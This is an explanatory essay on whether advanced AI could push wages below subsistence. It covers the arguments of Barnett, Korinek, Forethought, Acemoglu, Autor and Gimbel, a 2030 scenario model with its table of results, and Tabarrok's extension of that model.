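Barnett (2025), writing for the research group Epoch AI, bases his argument in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* on these other inputs. In the short run, ordinary physical capital may be the scarce one. The world's computing power doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American railroad network would take a huge amount of planning and permits. AI workers could therefore multiply much faster than the infrastructure they need, as in the first example above, where labor grew eightfold and capital didn't grow. Barnett doesn't think this settles whether wages would fall, because AI would also speed up construction and invention. He finds it plausible that wages hold steady or rise for many years after AGI.

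Korinek argues that technology must eventually stop improving at a meaningful rate. If productivity grew 1 percent a year for 30,000 years, it would multiply by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Land and energy will still be scarce when technology stops improving, so more AI workers will push wages down even if capital grows with them.

In a Malthusian economy, wages cannot stay below subsistence, because hunger shrinks the workforce. This limit disappears if AI can replace human workers. The lowest sustainable wage is then the cost of running an AI system. Barnett expects such a system to produce more than a person for the same energy, because it never tires or loses concentration.

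In the land example, with a land share of 10 percent and no improvement in technology, a wage that starts at 20 times subsistence falls to subsistence only after capital and labor have grown about ten trillionfold, which would take a century of growth at 35 percent a year. The amount of food a wage buys can fall much sooner. If land makes up half the cost of growing food, the thousandfold expansion of capital and labor that halves the general wage cuts the amount of food it buys by a factor of about 32. That would take the same worker below subsistence, unless farming came to use much less land. The disagreement with Restrepo is therefore about whether AI can expand or replace the scarce inputs to food and shelter as fast as it multiplies workers.

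Barnett guesses, without deriving the numbers from a model, that there is a 1 in 3 chance of wages crashing below subsistence before 2045 and a 2 in 3 chance before 2125. He allows that technology may keep raising the value of human work, that laws may shield workers from competition, that customers may prefer to hire people, and that nobody may trust AI with decisions in management and government for some time. His forecast covers only wages, and he is broadly optimistic that people could live well on investments, government support and charity.

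## Whether machines would replace all human work

Barnett's list of things that could protect wages includes laws that shield workers, customers' preference for people, and distrust of machines. All three would keep people in work that machines can do, so Korinek's first premise holds only if machines are capable, customers accept them, and the law allows them. In his 2024 policy paper, Korinek supposes that AGI has arrived and that robots soon match people at physical work, then gives eight reasons why demand for human labor might remain. He expects four to fade and thinks the other four could last longer because they are rooted in human nature and values.

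### Roles that could outlast AGI

People would keep some work because companies need time to build and install the machines. Korinek expects consultants and car workers to lose their jobs sooner than government employees, because governments face less competition. Other jobs depend on skills that nobody has written down, so machines would have to learn them by practice. He thinks robots would master cleaning quickly, since it is a large market where mistakes do little harm, while restoring antique clocks might take longer. Even there, he expects teaching a machine to be quicker than teaching another person.

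Distrust of AI and the law would protect some professionals for a while. Korinek predicts that many doctors, lawyers and financial advisers will become a "human veneer", passing on an AI system's advice and knowing that their own judgment would often make it worse. The law currently requires judges, legislators and company officers to be human. Korinek expects trust in AI to grow as younger customers replace older ones, and thinks legislatures may eventually relax some of these rules, for example to make medical care easier to get.

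Humans would keep roles longer where the customer cares that a human does the work. Parents may want a person to look after their children, and patients may want a therapist who can really share their pain. Soccer fans may not be impressed when robots beat a human team, and many believers would want a person to perform religious rites. Korinek adds the job of judging whether AI systems act on human values. Those values keep changing, and AI systems that only checked one another might drift away from them.

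Korinek doubts that jobs in which people prefer a human would preserve labor's present share of income, because no other labor would still be scarce. A patient who insists on a human therapist also gives up more as machine therapists improve, so he expects demand for human service to decline even among people who sincerely prefer it.

Competition among workers could also lower pay in the jobs that machines don't take over. On Clearer Thinking, Korinek considered what would happen if AI could completely replace radiologists. Many of them would move into general practice, where the extra supply of doctors would lower everyone's income. The same could happen in childcare, even if no parent ever accepted a robot, because millions of former office workers looking for childcare jobs would push down the pay. A job that machines never take over therefore protects wages only if demand for it is large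 relative to the number of people who need work.

### How much people will pay for human service

Brynjolfsson and McAfee are more hopeful because they think people want other people to serve them. If they are right, this weakens Korinek's second premise as well as his first. A machine's price limits a worker's wage only if customers see the machine as a substitute for the worker, and customers paying for human company don't.

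*Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, explains how even a very mild preference of this kind could keep the labor share high, or even drive it to 100 percent. Machines can multiply almost without limit, while the number of workers can't exceed the number of people. As machine-made goods become plentiful, people benefit less from each additional one. The essay's argument applies if that benefit falls by more than half each time the quantity doubles.

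Suppose households spend 99 percent of their income on machine-made goods and 1 percent on human service. Each time the quantity of goods doubles, the value of one more good falls to a quarter of what it was, while the amount of human service and its value to the customer stay the same. An hour of service then trades for four times as many goods. Since households have only twice as many goods, spending on service doubles relative to spending on goods. After ten doublings, human service takes about 91 percent of spending. But if the value of one more good falls by only 30 percent with each doubling, the share of human service shrinks from 1 percent to less than 0.1 percent after ten doublings.

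This argument uses the same assumptions as Korinek's about what machines can do but leads to the opposite conclusion. It depends on people tiring of machine-made goods quickly, which is its weak point. They might tire slowly if AI keeps inventing new things to buy, or if machine services get good enough to satisfy part of the desire for human ones. The preference for human service is also far from universal, since few bank customers, for instance, would pay extra to have a teller hand them their cash.

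### When one remaining task raises wages

Wages can also rise because machines cannot do something. On the podcast in April 2026, Korinek gave the deliberately extreme example of an economy in which a human has to approve everything machines produce. That approval would be very valuable because the output would be worthless without it. He sees the Industrial Revolution the same way. Machines took over spinning and weaving but needed operators, and each operator could oversee far more output than a hand weaver could produce.

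Suppose each machine makes $1,000 worth of goods a day, and a person needs an hour to approve them. A hundred people working eight hours a day can approve the output of 800 machines. With 8,000 machines, most of the goods go unapproved, and another hour of human work is worth up to $1,000. With only 80 machines, the people have ten times as many hours as they need, and another hour is worth nothing, as in Korinek and Juelfs' example of the on-switches.

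Korinek estimated on the podcast that only 10 to 20 percent of the economy is purely cognitive work, depending on the measure. The rest involves at least some physical interaction, so AI is hard to use there without robots. If robots lag far behind AI, physical work could be the bottleneck that keeps wages up. In 2024 Korinek thought that robots able to do every human task were probably more than five years away. He saw the bottleneck as temporary, however, because he thought AGI would design such robots if people had not already done so.

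### Acemoglu, Autor and Gimbel

A paper from the Carnegie Endowment reduces the debate about AI and jobs to two questions: when AI will complete many work tasks reliably, and how strongly and quickly new jobs will appear. Daron Acemoglu disagrees with Korinek mainly about the first. In 2024 he forecast that AI would raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66 percent over ten years, as 梁 (2026) recounts in *谁想体验一把集体失业？*, a Chinese article on the dispute. Total factor productivity is the part of output that comes from better methods and technology instead of more workers or capital. To get his forecast, Acemoglu multiplied the share of tasks that AI would affect by the average cost saving on them.

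On Clearer Thinking, Korinek did not object to this method. He said that multiplying small numbers produces an even smaller one, and that Acemoglu's numbers might have been fair for the AI systems of 2024 but did not account for how fast AI was improving. In 2023, he and his co-authors forecast that AI would add 1.5 percentage points to annual growth for a decade, which would make the economy about 16 percent larger. He considers the best argument against explosive growth to be that extra intelligence may bring diminishing returns. A system far smarter than any human might solve some problems only a little better, at a much higher cost.

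Despite his low forecast, Acemoglu is still concerned about workers. In July 2026, hundreds of economists called for immediate action on AI's economic impact (ABC News, *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact*, 2026). According to Axios, Acemoglu signed their statement and said that "steering AI must be a first priority".

David Autor disagrees with Korinek more about the second question. *The Wall Street Journal* interviewed both men and the economist Martha Gimbel in June 2026, according to MIT's *Is an AI Jobs Apocalypse Coming?* (2026). Autor repeated his view that technology also creates new work. He did not expect a world where "human judgment, moral reasoning, empathy and know-how have no economic value", MIT News reports. Korinek could accept this, because his argument requires only that these abilities stop being scarce enough to earn a living wage.

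Autor takes the possibility of full automation seriously. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) propose a framework that covers outcomes from gradual automation to the complete obsolescence of human labor. They expect AI to change the value of expertise rather than simply eliminate jobs. In related work from 2025, they find that automating an occupation's inexpert tasks raises the wage for the job that remains, while automating its expert tasks lowers it. An accountant could gain from software that enters receipts but lose from software that gives tax advice.

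Gimbel focuses on the transition. In Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore*, she says the pressing question about the coming technological shock is "how painful is it going to be?" Many economists quoted or described there think the debate should focus less on where the economy ends up. That is a reasonable priority for policy in the next few years, but it doesn't answer Korinek's claim about the end point.

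### Three scenarios for 2030

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, published in September 2026, Korinek and colleagues put these disagreements into a single model. They divide workers into those in cognitive occupations, who make up 62 percent of employment, and everyone else. The cognitive group is much larger than Korinek's 10 to 20 percent because it includes managers, teachers, nurses and salespeople, whose work is partly physical. In the model, AI affects only the cognitive occupations. Workers who lose cognitive jobs have to look for new ones, mostly in the other group, and this takes time.

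Users of the model choose how many tasks AI can affect, how widely people use it, how much it raises productivity, how often it replaces workers instead of helping them, and how many new tasks appear for people. The three scenarios have no probabilities attached. The table's percentage changes compare 2030 with an economy without AI.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
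| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Average wage | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
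| Labor share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Total labor income | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |

The productivity calculation is much like Acemoglu's. Productivity rises by 0.7 percent in the modest scenario, close to his forecast for a whole decade, and by 13.4 percent in the extreme scenario. Most of the disagreement between Acemoglu and people who expect a transformation therefore comes from the numbers they put into the formula.

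In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Cognitive workers as a group earn 31 percent less, but total labor income hardly changes because workers in other occupations gain nearly as much as cognitive workers lose.

These results assume that wages in cognitive occupations adjust slowly. If wages adjust at once, unemployment among cognitive workers is 2.6 percent, slightly below its normal level, but their wages are 42 percent lower than without AI. Almost everyone can find work, but for many people it pays much less, which is Korinek's point about the lump of labor fallacy.

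The average wage also depends on how readily investors supply more capital. The baseline assumes that the capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in the rental price of capital. If it grows by only 1 percent, the average wage in the extreme scenario is 9.2 percent lower than without AI. If capital is available in any amount at an unchanged price, the wage is 30.1 percent higher.

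Weak AI can be worse for workers than powerful AI. If a machine does $100 worth of human work for $95, the economy gains $5, but the workers lose $100 in pay and have to look for other jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this "so-so automation". Korinek and colleagues simulate a case in which AI spreads as in the substantial scenario but replaces workers as often as in the extreme one, and capital is hard to expand. GDP is 7.2 percent higher, but workers' total income falls by an amount equal to 4.3 percent of GDP without AI. Compensating cognitive workers would take 84 percent of the economy's gain. So even if AI's effect on productivity is as small as Acemoglu forecast, wages could still fall.

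### What the extreme scenario implies for full automation

Alex Tabarrok used the authors' code to extend all three scenarios to ten years. He found that workers as a group would need a net transfer only in the modest scenario, because growth makes up for their smaller share of income in the other two. He takes the extreme scenario as evidence that a falling labor share need not make workers poorer.

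Tabarrok introduces his own paper on the subject in Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026), which starts from an economy that grows 2 percent a year per person and pays 60 percent of its income to labor. If the labor share falls to 45 percent over ten years, growth must be about 5 percent a year to keep labor income on its old path. A fall to 30 percent requires growth of about 9 percent, and a fall to 10 percent requires about 22 percent.

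Tabarrok also thinks the paper is too pessimistic about compensation. The paper estimates that restoring the income of cognitive workers in the extreme scenario would take about 9 percent of GDP, and says that transfers of this size in response to technological change have no precedent. Tabarrok replies that much of the adjustment would happen as accountants retire and young people choose nursing instead. He also notes that American unemployment benefits reached about 2.5 percent of GDP in 2020, and that Britain once paid slaveowners about 5 percent of GDP in compensation for abolition. Both precedents are well below 9 percent, and the British payment was a single settlement. His point about retirement is stronger, but he acknowledges that this kind of adjustment would help little by 2030.

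Neither the scenarios nor Tabarrok's extension tests Korinek's claim about full automation. In the model, AI never takes over the work of electricians, cleaners or care workers, so these workers become scarce and their wages rise by a third, which keeps total labor income level. The authors leave out rapid progress in robotics, and say this is largely why they stop at 2030. Even in the extreme scenario, machines take over only about 27 percent of the work people now do. In Korinek and Suh's simulation, wages also rise during partial automation and collapse only after machines do about 80 percent of all tasks. Labor income could therefore be stable in 2030 whether or not a collapse came later.

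### The evidence in late 2026

AI has so far had little visible effect on the labor market as a whole. In July, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* that Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics and a co-author of the scenarios, saw no significant impact in the United States. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within years. Korinek and colleagues also describe the effects so far as muted, and they say the evidence on starting wages in occupations exposed to AI is mixed.

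One reason may be that people still use AI for so little of their work. Their starting estimates for mid-2026 are that AI affected about 14 percent of the economy's tasks and that people used it for about a tenth of the work on those tasks, or about 1.4 percent of all work. That share would barely show up in national statistics, even if the extreme scenario were under way. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* offers a more lasting reason, that AI may take over many of the tasks within jobs without taking the jobs themselves.

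AI's abilities have advanced faster than its use. Spencer Greenberg, the host of Clearer Thinking, said in April 2026 that Anthropic's coding tool had cut the time he needed for some software projects from a month to a few days. Korinek replied that projects like these, which nobody would have done without AI, may add little to the economy. But he thought that AI systems were probably close to being able to improve themselves.

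Nearly all of the difference between the three scenarios appears after 2027. Korinek told Axios, in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), that the next year or two would show how quickly AI was improving and spreading, and how much it was raising productivity. The pace of robotics matters at least as much to his first premise, because most work is partly physical.
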